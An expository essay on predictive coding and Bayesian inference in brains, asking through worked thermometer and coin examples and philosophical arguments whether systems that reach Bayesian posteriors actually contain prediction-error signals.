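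In probabilistic population codes, which Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed in 2006, neurons do a similar sum with spikes, the brief electrical pulses they use to signal. Suppose each neuron in a group responds most strongly to one preferred temperature, and its average response falls off on either side as a bell curve with a variance of 20. Suppose also that the preferred temperatures are evenly spread and that spike counts vary independently, following the Poisson distribution. Then each spike is equivalent to a rough measurement of the temperature, centred on that neuron's preferred value, with a precision of 1/20, or 0.05.

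Suppose each spike adds 0.05 to the precision. One group of neurons represents the prior with 5 spikes whose preferred temperatures average 10, for a precision of 0.25. A second group responds to the thermometer with 10 spikes that average 16, for a precision of 0.5. Each neuron in a third group adds the spikes of the two neurons, one from each of the first two groups, that share its preferred temperature. The third group therefore fires 15 spikes, with an average of (5 × 10 + 10 × 16)/15 = 14 and a precision of 15 × 0.05 = 0.75.

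The circuit stores a pattern of spike counts and, at each step, adds the pattern evoked by the new reading. It needs no separate gain, because a less reliable reading evokes fewer spikes and so has less weight in the sum. But the spike counts keep growing. After 20 such readings the third group would have to fire 205 spikes, and since real neurons have a maximum firing rate, a working circuit needs some way to scale its activity down.

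Echeveste, Ferrante and colleagues (2022) raise a different difficulty in *Bridging physiological and perceptual views of autism*. The standard version of the theory requires the variance of a neuron's spike count to stay in a fixed ratio to its mean, but recordings from the cortex show that the stimulus changes this variability. They favour sampling, in which the variability is part of the inference.

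A sampling scheme stores one candidate value at a time and moves between candidates so that it spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. In the Metropolis algorithm, a standard version, each step proposes a random move. The algorithm always accepts a move to a more probable value. It accepts a move to a less probable value with a probability equal to the new value's posterior probability divided by the current one's. For the thermometer, the log posterior is, up to a constant, 10.5s − 0.375s², which is 73.5 at 14 degrees and 72 at 16 degrees. A proposed move from 14 to 16 is accepted with probability e^−1.5, or about 0.22, while the reverse move is always accepted. Over many steps, the visited values have a mean of 14 and a variance of 4/3.

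The algorithm never needs the overall probability of the data, p(D), which is often the hardest part of Bayes' rule to calculate, because it cancels from the ratio. It can also find more than one answer. With the instrument that measures the square of a quantity, a sampler that can cross between the two peaks would spend about 82 per cent of its time near 3 and the rest near −3, whereas the predictive coding network found only one of them. But sampling takes time, because a few samples give only a rough estimate. In the thermometer example, the average of ten independent samples would typically be off by about 0.37 degrees.

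Echeveste and colleagues simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that infers the content of small image patches. Each excitatory cell's activity represents one unknown, the strength of an edge at a particular orientation. After optimisation, the activity of these cells fluctuated with nearly the same means and spreads as the posteriors that an ideal Bayesian observer would calculate. The network also produced a strong burst of activity when an image appeared and rapid oscillations whose frequency changed with the stimulus, as the cortex does.

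This network is an example of direct variable coding, in which neurons encode the estimated quantities themselves and not the errors in predicting them. The simplest case is a single unit for the thermometer. Predictive coding moves its estimate μ at a rate proportional to (16 − μ)/2 − (μ − 10)/4. Multiplying out the brackets gives

10.5 − 0.75μ

A unit with a constant input of 10.5 and a leak that drains 0.75 of its current value follows the same path as the predictive coding network. With the same step size, it passes through 10, 12, 13 and 13.5 on its way to 14. But it holds only its estimate and its constant input. It has no separate units for the sensory error and the prior error, which are still 2 and 4 when the predictive coding network settles.

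Inference can also be done without gradual steps. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) places predictive coding in a family of methods for approximate Bayesian inference that differ in a few choices. Predictive coding combines Gaussian assumptions, a point estimate and repeated steps. Sparse coding, a theory in which only a few neurons are active for any one image, replaces the Gaussian prior with one that favours values near zero. An amortised variational autoencoder replaces the repeated steps with one pass through a trained neural network. For the thermometer, with the prior and the noise fixed, such a network would only need to multiply the reading by 2/3 and add 10/3. Training would use errors to find those two numbers, but the trained network would reach 14 without comparing the reading with anything.

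### Error coding without inference

The other half of Aitchison and Lengyel's argument requires that some systems calculate prediction errors for a purpose other than Bayesian inference. Engineers have built such systems for decades. Suppose the brightness along a row of pixels is 100, 101, 103, 102. A transmitter can send 100 and then only the changes, +1, +2 and −1, which take fewer bits than the full values. The receiver adds each change to the previous value and recovers the row exactly. Both ends use an error signal in the strict sense, since altering one of the transmitted changes would alter the reconstruction. Yet the scheme has no prior or posterior over a hidden variable, and it does not weight the errors by their reliability.

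Spratling's *A Review of Predictive Coding Algorithms* discusses a similar proposal for the retina, in which each point uses the recent average and nearby points to estimate the light it should receive, subtracts the estimate, and sends on the remainder. The remainder covers a smaller range than the original signal, so the same channel can carry it more accurately. But if the retina sends only the remainder, the rest of the brain can't recover the original signal. A remainder of 2 could mean 100 against an expected 98 or 52 against an expected 50. In Kailath's whitening, by contrast, the receiver knows the starting belief and the variances, so the errors keep all the information in the original signal.

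Prediction does not require sending errors. Engineers who use linear predictive coding, which predicts each sample of a signal from earlier ones, often keep the fitted coefficients and discard the errors, for example to recognise a sound by comparing its coefficients with known ones. A researcher's blog post, *Predictive coding in machines and brains* (2020), draws the same distinction for neural networks that learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. A compression system outputs its errors, while these networks supply other programs with the internal features they have learned.

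The philosopher Mark Sprevak sorts out the resulting confusion in *Predictive coding I* (2024), the first of a series of articles on what the theory is committed to. He lists claims that people often identify with predictive coding, although each could be true without it:

- the brain encodes its sensory signals efficiently;
- prior beliefs shape perceptual experience;
- cognition involves minimising prediction error;
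- the brain is an engine for probabilistic inference;
- the brain learns and uses a generative model, a model of how causes in the world produce its sensory input.

The schemes above show why these are separate claims. Echeveste and colleagues' network has a prior and performs probabilistic inference under a generative model, but it encodes variables directly. The pixel transmitter encodes efficiently but has no beliefs. The claim about minimising prediction error is the easiest to confuse with the theory, because the estimate of 14 minimises the precision-weighted squared errors however a system finds it. The information filter finds it by adding, so a system can minimise an error in this sense without representing the error.

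Researchers also disagree about where predictive coding belongs among Marr's levels. Aitchison and Lengyel treat it as an algorithmic and representational motif. Spratling places it at the computational level, as the goal of fitting an internal model to the senses by reducing error, and reviews five predictive coding algorithms. If he is right, saying that a brain does predictive coding doesn't specify which procedure it uses. His preferred algorithm divides the input by the prediction, whereas Rao and Ballard's subtracts the prediction from the input. For an input of 16 and a prediction of 10, division gives 1.6 and subtraction gives 6. A perfect prediction gives 1 in his algorithm and 0 in theirs. His algorithm also sends predictions, not errors, from one cortical region to the next.

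A ratio still compares the input with what the system expected, and its logarithm is a difference, so this algorithm corrects errors in any useful sense. But a physiologist who searched the connections between regions for Rao and Ballard's error signal would be looking in the wrong place. Aitchison and Lengyel's classification is therefore more useful for the question about mechanisms, since it focuses on the steps a system takes.

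### What separates the algorithms

The view has to explain why the steps matter when the results agree in exact arithmetic. Philosophers generally hold that a physical system runs an algorithm only if its states and transitions mirror the algorithm's, so the two clerks run different algorithms. In practice, the algorithms differ in how they respond to faults and noise and in the resources they use.

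Suppose a fault doubles the stored precision of the prior, from 0.25 to 0.5. The correcting system still starts from 10 degrees, but its gain falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so it estimates 13. The additive system still stores the product 2.5, which together with the wrong precision now implies a prior mean of 5. It adds 8, divides 10.5 by 0.5 + 0.5, and estimates 10.5. The same fault produces different mistakes in the two systems, as Marr expected of different algorithms.

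Noise can favour transmitting either the observation itself or its difference from the prediction. A channel that can transmit only 16 distinct levels has to space them 4 degrees apart to cover temperatures from −20 to 40 degrees, but can space them 1 degree apart to cover errors from −7.5 to 7.5 degrees. Sending the error is therefore more accurate, provided the receiver knows the prediction. Neurons, however, may transmit very small errors poorly. Whittington and Bogacz, in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, show that a predictive coding network matches the standard training method for neural networks only in a limit where its error units are almost inactive. They doubt that real neurons, which signal in spikes, could encode errors reliably under those conditions.

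Error coding has an energy advantage when the world is predictable, because the error neurons then have little to signal, although the value neurons must still hold the estimate. In a population code, by contrast, a firmer belief takes more spikes. But firing rates cannot be negative, so Rao and Ballard's circuit needs some other way to represent negative errors, such as a second set of neurons or a constant background rate that firing can fall below. Spratling considers the existing version of the circuit with only positive rates too complex to be biologically plausible.

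Whether error neurons save connections depends on the numbers of inputs and possible causes. In the basic error network that Spratling describes, every input has an error neuron, which is connected in both directions to every neuron that represents a possible cause. With 1,000 inputs and 100 causes, that takes 1,000 error neurons and 200,000 connections. Multiplying out the equations, as for the single unit, removes the error neurons. The inputs then connect directly to the cause neurons, which inhibit one another, for a total of 110,000 connections. With 100 inputs and 1,000 causes, the error network still needs 200,000 connections, but the direct one needs 1.1 million. Error neurons also help with learning, because the rule that adjusts the network's connections uses the leftover error, which a circuit without error neurons has to obtain in some other way.

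Handling precision also takes computation. If reliability never changes, the gain settles at a constant, which a circuit can build into the strength of a connection. If reliability varies from one observation to the next, as when a cloud dims the light, an error-correcting circuit has to compute a new gain each time. Mathys and Weber's model therefore passes precision upward along with its errors. A population code receives the precision with the evidence, in the number of spikes, and can postpone the division. Some decisions don't require the division at all. For example, to judge whether the temperature is more likely above 12 degrees than below, a circuit can check whether 10.5 exceeds 12 × 0.75, which is 9, without dividing 10.5 by 0.75.

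Echeveste and colleagues show that such differences matter for explanations of autism. Some researchers have proposed that autistic people give sensory evidence too much weight relative to prior beliefs, and predictive coding can explain this through an excessive gain on prediction errors. Echeveste and colleagues weakened the inhibitory connections in their network, and also scaled down excitation to keep its resting activity the same. The network's estimates shifted toward the sensory evidence, much as an ideal observer's did when they gave it a broader prior. In the first account the overweighting comes from amplified errors, and in the second it comes from reduced inhibition in a circuit without prediction errors. The simulation shows that the second account is possible, but only evidence from brains could show which is correct. The burst of activity when a stimulus appears, which researchers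 have often taken as a signature of predictive coding, can't distinguish the two because direct variable coding also produces it.

*How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) groups the proposed neural codes into population codes, sampling codes and distributed distributional codes. In the last of these, each neuron's activity represents the expected value of some function of the unknown, such as its square. The categories can overlap. In a simple model of the primary visual cortex, a circuit that draws samples of image features also qualifies as a linear population code when an experimenter decodes the stimulus from its activity. The label depends partly on whether one is describing what the circuit infers or what an observer can decode from its activity.

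It is similarly unclear whether some systems encode errors. *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural* (2024), a survey of models built from spiking neurons, divides them into those with dedicated error neurons, those that hold errors in the membrane potential (the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane), and those in which the errors are only implicit. The single leaky unit is hard to place. It has no error neuron, but when its estimate is 10, its net input is 10.5 − 7.5, or 3, which equals the prediction error of 6 multiplied by the reading's precision of 0.5. If the input and the leak meet on a neuron's membrane, that quantity physically exists there and drives the update. The information filter and the population code never store or add such a quantity, so the claim that they correct an error is false at the algorithmic level. Whether the leaky unit corrects an error depends on whether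 a sum of currents counts as a variable of the system or only as a term in an equation describing it.

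## The view that "prediction error" is a choice of description

Some philosophers extend the doubt about the leaky unit to prediction errors in general. They think that the mathematics does not determine what the error in an update is, and that a neuroscientist who calls a brain signal an "error" has chosen one of several labels that fit the recordings equally well.

### One update, several errors

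A drawer holds three coins that look alike and land heads with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone draws one at random, so each coin has a prior probability of 1/3, and the first flip is a head. Bayes' rule gives posterior probabilities of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. At least three calculations produce these values.

One way is to add logarithms. The natural logarithm of each prior is −1.10, and those of the three likelihoods are −1.61, −0.69 and −0.22, so the sums are −2.71, −1.79 and −1.32. Exponentiating these gives 0.067, 0.167 and 0.267, and dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives the posterior.

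Another calculation compares each coin with the average. Let p be a coin's current probability, L the probability it gave to the observed result, and L̄ the average of L over all the coins, weighted by their current probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies p by L/L̄, so the change in p is

p × (L − L̄)/L̄

The probability of the third coin rises by 1/3 × (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.2. The error is 0.3, the difference between the probability of heads for this coin (0.8) and for the mixture of coins (0.5).

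The last calculation starts from the flip itself. Before the flip, the predicted probability of heads was m = 0.5, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and all three coins share it. Each coin then needs a gain of its own. If θ is the coin's heads-probability, the gain is

p × (θ − m)/(m × (1 − m))

For the third coin the gain is 1/3 × 0.3/0.25, or 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.5 is again 0.2.

| Coin | Log total | Likelihood minus average | Outcome error | Gain on the outcome error | Change | New probability |
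|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.71 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | −1.79 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | −1.32 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.533 |

The middle coin shows the disagreement best. By the first formula its error is 0, and by the second it has the same error of 0.5 as the other coins, but its probability doesn't change. The formulas also give different errors on later flips. After the first head, the predicted probability of another is 0.62. If a second head follows, the third coin's error is 0.18 by the first formula and 0.38 by the second, but both raise its probability to 0.688. It is easy to define the error in other ways. Dividing L by L̄, as Spratling would, gives the third coin an error of 1.6 on the first flip, where 1 means no error. An analyst can also measure every coin's evidence from a fixed baseline, which becomes important with transformers.

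The formula p × (L − L̄)/L̄ is also a standard equation for natural selection. Suppose three equally common strains of bacteria survive a dose of antibiotic with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their shares among the survivors are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The third strain's share rises by 0.2 because it survives better than average. Hardly anyone would call this correcting a prediction error, although the arithmetic is identical.

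A defender of the error-correction view can answer that some error forms are better than others. If the gain may be chosen after the flip, any change can be written as a correction. For example, a rise of 0.2 is 0.2/7 times an "error" of 7. So it is reasonable to require a gain that the system could fix before the flip. The outcome error meets this condition, because the third coin's gain is 0.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The comparison of likelihoods generally does not, because L̄ depends on the result. Before the second flip, L̄ is 0.62 for a head and 0.38 for a tail. Under this condition, only the units of the error for a coin flip remain open to choice, and the gain's numerator is the covariance that Fujisaki and colleagues found in the general filtering equation.

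This is a good reason to prefer one equation, but it doesn't show that a system which reaches the posterior uses that equation. A system that held three errors, one for each coin, would give the same answers as one that held a single error and three gains, or one that held only the log totals.

### What a neural signal means

The philosopher Rosa Cao raised a related doubt about neurons in 2020. In predictive coding, errors travel up the visual system and predictions travel down, whereas in an older account, information about the stimulus travels up and signals that adjust the neurons' responses travel down. Cao objects that philosophers who champion the predictive account have given no rule for deciding what a neural signal means. Without one, anyone can replace "prediction" with "context" and "error" with "stimulus information", and no spike or connection in the account would change. She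 concludes that no data could ever favour one set of labels over the other.

In the thermometer example, the prediction is 10 degrees, the reading is 16, and an error unit sends 6 to another part of the system. As with Kailath's innovations, a receiver that already has the prediction learns as much from 6 as it would from 16. If the content of a signal is whatever it allows a receiver to find out, then the signal means "16 degrees" as much as it means "6 degrees warmer than predicted". Engineers who transmit differences avoid this ambiguity by specifying the code in advance. Nobody specified a code for the brain, so on Cao's argument only the signal's effect on its receiver can settle what it means.

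Some neurons in Rao and Ballard's model respond to short bars but not to long ones. A predictive theorist interprets their activity as leftover error, while a traditional physiologist interprets the same neurons as detectors of short lines whose response depends on the surroundings. Cao points out that once training has fixed the connection strengths, the numbers in the model fit either interpretation.

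Something similar happens with neurons that fire less and less while a stimulus stays in view. The cause might be a prediction that has come to match the stimulus, or fatigue as the cell uses up its physical resources. Experimenters have trouble separating the two, because a stimulus that has been present for longer is also more expected. Some have tried to change expectations with a separate cue, but the cue's effect depends on past experience with it, which is another confound. Cao is tempted to say that if talk of expectations helps to explain the system, fatigue may simply be how expectations take effect. This favors the predictive account, but it also leaves the two sides with less to disagree about.

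Cao limits her argument to perception over short periods, while connections stay fixed, and accepts that prediction errors may have a distinctive role in learning. She also separates claims about meaning from claims about physical signals. Noise-cancelling headphones produce a sound wave that cancels outside noise, and a brain circuit might do something similar, with inhibition from above cancelling excitation from below. A theory that this happens in particular, identified cells would be specific enough to test by experiment. So her objection applies mainly to how neuroscientists describe the leftover activity, and much less to whether there is any.

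### Agnosticism about Bayesian models

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, start with a more basic question, whether anyone should yet believe that minds work with probabilities. When a model predicts well, a realist takes its success to show that it gives knowledge of the entities and processes it posits, including unobservable ones, while an anti-realist treats the model as a tool and stays agnostic or sceptical about its unobservable parts. Colombo and colleagues recommend anti-realism about Bayesian models of the mind, and they explicitly apply it to the posits of Clark and Hohwy's theory, including predictions, prediction errors and the weighting of errors by precision.

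Part of their case is that cognitive scientists have mostly ignored other formal theories of uncertainty, five of which they discuss. One of these, the theory of imprecise probability, represents a person's ignorance as a set of probability distributions. Suppose nobody has said how the coin was picked from the drawer, and the person considers every prior between (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for the three coins. The predicted probability of heads then ranges from 0.38 to 0.62, and the prediction error after a head is also a range, so there is no single number for an error unit to hold.

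The alternatives also seem to explain some behaviour better. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, one urn holds fifty red and fifty black balls and another holds a hundred red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who don't mind whether they bet on red or black from either urn still prefer to draw from the urn whose proportions they know. A standard Bayesian should be indifferent between the urns as well, whereas a theory with sets of probabilities can allow for this aversion to ambiguity. In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although people expect small objects to be lighter. Researchers have called this effect "anti-Bayesian" because perception moves away from the prior.

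Colombo and colleagues finish with a Bayesian argument. Let H be a theory that fits the evidence, let a be the probability that an alternative explanation exists, and let β be the probability that H is true even if one does. If H must be true when there is no alternative, its prior probability is aβ + (1 − a), which is 0.28 when a = 0.9 and β = 0.2. If the probability of seeing the evidence when H is false, α, is 0.8, observing the evidence raises the probability of H only from 0.28 to 0.33. Ten independent successes of this kind would raise it to about 0.78, but Colombo and colleagues doubt that the successes of Bayesian models are independent, or that the models strictly imply the data.

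All of this depends on the inputs, and someone who thinks good alternatives are rare will choose smaller values of a and α and end up close to certainty. Colombo and colleagues also present four of the five rivals as compatible with Bayesianism, and note that evidence for Bayes also confirms its generalisations, such as imprecise probability. They know of no proposals for how neurons might carry out three of the five. Still, they recommend an "instrumental agnosticism", which only requires the evidence to be inconclusive. Someone who suspends judgment on whether the brain makes predictions also has to suspend judgment on whether it holds errors in them.

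### A description that always fits

Theorists of the free-energy principle, Friston's general framework built around the quantity that predictive coding reduces, have also made a claim that seems to support the descriptive view. Friston (2019), in *Waves of prediction*, distinguishes two routes to the predictive brain. The "low road" starts from perception and the old proposal that it is a kind of unconscious inference. The "high road" starts from the physics of systems that organise and maintain themselves, and leads to the result that such systems "can always be cast as" making Bayesian inferences about their world.

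In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston considers systems with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which everything outside must act on what is inside. Mathematically, it looks "as if" the inside were explaining its sensory input with a model of the causes. By "as if" he means a mathematical equivalence that "lends itself to multiple interpretations". He compares it to an astronomer's treatment of the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. That description is exact at the scale of orbits, but landing on the moon requires a finer one that includes craters.

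If every system of this kind can be described as inferring, then learning that one of them can be described that way tells us only that it is a system of this kind. Michael Rescorla illustrates this in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* with an example adapted from Daniel Dennett. One could say that a lectern stays where it is because it values being in the best place in the universe and is confident that it is already there. This description fits the lectern's behavior perfectly but adds nothing to the law of inertia.

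*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a more exact way to ask how freely such descriptions fit. It defines a machine as a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the input. To interpret the machine as Bayesian, an observer supplies a model of some outside world and a map that assigns a belief about that world to each state. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs always change as Bayes' rule requires when the machine changes state. It can be consistent even if the model doesn't match the machine's actual surroundings.

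Every machine has a consistent interpretation if the model is trivial, meaning that it contains nothing to learn, but not every machine has a non-trivial one. A clerk who notes down only the latest flip cannot be interpreted as working out which of the three coins he holds, because a second head should change his belief but doesn't change what he has written. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states has a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. If the machine is noisy enough to jump from any state to any other after any input, it has only the trivial interpretation. Their results are for exact Bayesian updating. Friston's claim also covers approximate inference, and they could not say whether it follows from a condition like theirs.

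But a machine that does qualify often does so under several interpretations. One of their examples counts heads and tails, like the tallying clerk, and they interpret it as estimating a coin's bias. Another keeps only the difference between the two counts, and they interpret it as deciding between two specific biases. The first machine can also be interpreted the second way, because its counts determine the difference.

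The prediction error depends on which interpretation we choose. Suppose the tallying clerk begins with empty columns and has now seen three heads and a tail. If she is estimating an unknown bias from a flat prior, her predicted probability of heads is 4/6, or 0.667. If she is deciding between a coin that lands heads three times in four and one that does so once in four, the odds are 9 to 1 for the first, and her predicted probability is 0.7. When another head arrives, the prediction error is 0.333 on the first interpretation and 0.3 on the second, although her tallies are the same in both cases. Virgo and colleagues say that the machine's internal workings cannot settle which interpretation is correct, though they leave open that wider facts might, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

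Critics object that predictive theories of the mind have this kind of freedom. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, call predictive processing, the broad theory that Clark and Hohwy defend, a "universal modeling tool" with no limit on its degrees of freedom. They conclude that it is a computational framework, not a theory that unifies cognitive science. According to *Predictive processing*, a critique of the same programme, most modelling work in the field redescribes existing models. Some of the freedom comes from the weighting of errors. A response of 6 fits an error of 6 with a weight of 1 as well as it fits an error of 2 with a weight of 3. Unless something else fixes the weight, the size of the response is no evidence about the size of the error.

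Friston does not offer the general result as evidence of error signals in the cortex. In *Waves of prediction* he separates the principle from what he calls process theories, which propose how neurons put it into practice, and he describes predictive coding as "just a theory" of this kind. Predictive coding has commitments that the principle lacks, and Friston lists some that every version must share: separate cells or populations for expectations and errors, an error unit for every expectation unit, and a negative feedback loop joining the two. The general description fits the tallying clerk, but she meets none of these requirements.

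He also shows that the mathematics determines little about the wiring. Moving the expectation units in the usual diagram down one level changes neither the inference nor the messages that pass between units, but predictions now travel up between regions, as in Spratling's algorithm. Anatomical evidence of predictions travelling up would therefore refute only one version of predictive coding.

### Beliefs without errors

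Rescorla uses the lectern example in defending Bayesian models. He is a realist about them, and he thinks the lectern's "beliefs" and the brain's differ in how much they explain. In his view, when a Bayesian model explains a good deal, we have reason to believe that the mind really has credal states (assignments of probability to hypotheses) much like those in the model. He takes the same attitude to subatomic particles, which physicists accept because theories that posit them explain so much.

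The philosopher Ned Block disagrees, partly because of a 2016 experiment on pea plants. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. Decision theory would recommend the same choices to an agent for whom caution is safe only when resources are plentiful. Pea plants have no nervous system and presumably don't represent probabilities, so Block suggests that evolution may also have given our perceptual systems Bayesian behaviour without their representing probabilities.

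Rescorla replies that nobody has built a Bayesian model of root growth that explains several phenomena together or yields precise predictions, whereas perceptual psychologists have built many such models of perception. He also argues from how quickly people adapt. In one experiment, participants in virtual reality judged distances they had travelled, and their estimates drifted toward the average of the distances they had recently covered, although they had no feedback beyond a few training trials. This is what one would expect if people have a prior that follows recent experience, but it is unclear why their behaviour would shift in that direction if they only act as if they had one. Block answers that whatever imitates a prior could also imitate a change of prior, which is possible but, as Rescorla says, not yet a worked-out explanation.

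If Rescorla is right, the brain really has priors and posteriors, but "prediction error" could still be only a choice of description. He says explicitly that his realism does not settle how neurons encode probabilities, and he counts population codes and sampling among the candidates. Neither needs an error unit. The tallying clerk could also adapt as the participants did without computing an error, by starting each new coin with a few strokes carried over from the last one.

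### Not knowing the mechanism

Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, think that this debate often confuses two distinctions. One is between black-box models, which relate a system's inputs to its outputs, and mechanistic models, which describe what happens in between. The other is between realism and instrumentalism, the view that a model is only a useful tool. Philosophers tend to pair black-box models with instrumentalism and mechanistic models with realism, but Williams and Drayson argue that all four combinations are possible. Physicists use models of ideal gases to explain real ones, and a black-box model can likewise explain something real while leaving out the mechanism.

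This weakens one common argument for the descriptive view. A description at Marr's computational level leaves the algorithm open, but there can still be a fact about which one the system runs. One of the clerks is subtracting, even though an observer who sees only their answers cannot tell which.

The argument also applies to mechanistic models, which can be tools too. Neuroscientists may talk as if a circuit represents errors without believing that it does. The underlying disagreement is about computation itself, and Williams and Drayson quote two philosophers on it. James Ladyman describes realism as the view that whether a physical system performs a given computation is at least sometimes independent of what people think. Valerie Hardcastle holds that the answer depends on the investigators' interests. On her view, researchers with a complete wiring diagram would still have some choice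 about whether to speak of errors.

### What relabelling leaves alone

A defender of predictive coding can accept Cao's point about labels and still keep the claim about mechanism. Whether the correcting clerk calls the number in his margin an error, a top-up or fresh evidence, tampering with it changes his next estimate. The tallying clerk has no such number on his paper, whatever words we use. Similarly, in the three-coin case, interfering with a circuit that has one error shared by all the hypotheses would have different effects from interfering with a circuit that has a separate error for each.

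This reply shows that subtraction can be a fact about a system, but "prediction error" implies more than subtraction. Suppose a circuit subtracts 10 from 16 and uses the remaining 6. If the 10 is a constant built into the wiring, the circuit removes a fixed offset and predicts nothing. If the 10 comes from the system's current estimate of the temperature, it will change when the estimate changes. An experimenter could test this by shifting the estimate, holding the reading at 16, and seeing whether the 6 changes. Cao's traditional physiologist could still call the subtracted number "context", but the word would then refer to a quantity that follows the system's expectations and is compared with the reading.

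## What would show that a system contains an error signal

The three views of error correction lead to different expectations about interventions, such as changing a system's estimate while its input stays the same. If Bayesian updating simply is error correction, every system that reaches the correct posterior should have an error signal. If error correction is one of several ways to do Bayesian updating, some of those systems will have an error signal and others won't, and an experimenter with access to their parts can find out which do. If "prediction error" is only a choice of description, no experiment should force anyone to adopt or abandon the term.

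### Two machines that agree

Two machines estimate a coin's bias using the two clerks' methods. The counting machine stores 7 heads and 3 tails, including the counts from its prior. The correcting machine stores a mean of 0.7 and a total of 10. It has a comparator, a part that receives a copy of the mean and subtracts it from the result of each flip.

The coin lands heads. The counting machine calculates 8/11, or 0.727, and the correcting machine calculates 0.7 + 0.3/11, which is also 0.727. Suppose an experimenter had clamped the comparator's copy of the prediction at 0.5 and left the stored mean at 0.7. The difference would have been 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the correcting machine would have calculated 0.7 + 0.5/11, or 0.745. The counting machine has no comparator, so it has no such copy to clamp.

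An experimenter can tell the two machines apart by changing the prediction used in the comparison separately from the estimate that the system goes on to correct. Changing the whole belief can't distinguish them, because it moves the starting point of both. After a head, the correcting machine gives 0.545 if its stored mean was set to 0.5, and the counting machine gives 6/11, which is also 0.545, if its tallies were reset to 5 and 5. An experiment that changes a person's expectations with a cue may well have this weakness.

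*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some pairs of systems cannot be distinguished by any amount of behavioural testing. In one pair, a network of noisy units connected in loops and a chain of units without loops have identical output probabilities for every input at the moment they respond. Recording one unit inside the system gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. In some of the paper's other networks, two unrecorded units affect the recorded ones only through the product of their reliabilities, so recordings of any length leave the two reliabilities undetermined. Setting one of those units directly, once, removes the ambiguity.

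Their theory also implies that an experimenter who accepts an error rate of α needs on average at least ln(1/α)/D trials to establish such a claim, where D is the evidence each trial gives against the closest system for which the claim is false. Suppose the correcting machine's output is noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the rival hypothesis is that the comparator's result has no effect. Under the clamp, the two hypotheses predict outputs of 0.745 and 0.727, so D is about 0.41. With α at 0.05, the experimenter needs at least about seven trials on average. If the experimenter can only flip coins and read the outputs, D is zero and no number of trials is enough.

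### Four tests

Four tests check whether a variable inside a system is an error signal:

- It is distinct from both the input and the estimate, so that an experimenter can change it and leave them alone.
- It changes when the prediction changes and the input does not.
- The update depends on it.
- Disturbing the prediction that feeds it changes the update in the direction and by the amount that the error form implies.

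Some variables pass several of these tests without being error signals:

| Variable | Distinct | Follows the prediction | Affects the update | Disturbance has the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result minus a fixed 0.5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Difference recorded but never used | yes | yes | no | no |
| Surprise alarm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Correcting machine's difference | yes | yes | yes | yes |

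A machine can subtract a fixed 0.5 from every result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and keep a running sum of what remains. After 7 heads and 3 tails the sum is 2, and the machine calculates its estimate as 0.5 + 2/10, or 0.7. Another head raises the sum to 2.5 and the estimate to 0.727. The machine reaches the exact posterior and subtracts 0.5 from every observation, but it never compares anything with its current belief.

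The surprise alarm is part of a counting machine built for coins that may change. When a result had a predicted probability below 0.4, the alarm goes off and the machine halves its old tallies before adding the new result. With 7 heads and 3 tails stored, a new head does not set off the alarm, and the estimate becomes 0.727. If an experimenter clamps the prediction that reaches the alarm to 0.5, the estimate is still 0.727. If the clamp is at 0.3, the alarm goes off, the tallies become 4.5 and 1.5, and the estimate is 0.75. The correcting machine would give 0.745 and 0.764 under the same two clamps, because its estimate rises by about 0.009 for every 0.1 the prediction is lowered. The alarm machine uses its predictions only to decide how much weight to give old results.

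The leaky unit, which moves its estimate μ at a rate of 10.5 − 0.75μ, has at most a combined error, with no separate sensory error. Even if its input and its leak meet on one membrane, so that their sum counts as a variable, the single leak replaces two predictions. In the predictive coding network for the thermometer, an experimenter can hold the prediction that reaches the sensory error unit at 12 while the estimate is still 10. The push on the estimate then falls from 3 to 2. In the leaky unit, the experimenter can hold only the whole leak. Holding it at its value for 12 degrees cuts the push from 3 to 1.5, as if the comparison with the prior had changed too.

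These tests resemble three criteria for representation that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes from earlier philosophy. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The clamp makes the comparator misrepresent the difference between the result and the machine's actual estimate, so that it holds 0.5 when the difference is only 0.3. The machine's answer is then wrong by exactly the amount that this mistake implies.

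### When a network implements an algorithm

An experimenter knows which part to clamp in a machine with labelled parts, but in a brain or a trained network must first decide which physical quantities correspond to "prediction" and "error". Causal abstraction is a formal account of when such a correspondence is good enough for the system to count as implementing an algorithm.

Causal abstraction treats both the system and the algorithm as causal models, each a set of variables with a rule that gives every variable its value from the others. A map translates the system's variables into the algorithm's. The system implements the algorithm if the map also matches their interventions, so that changing the system, letting it run and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*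 (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself locate each of the algorithm's variables in the system. For that, the map must also assign each one its own group of the system's variables.

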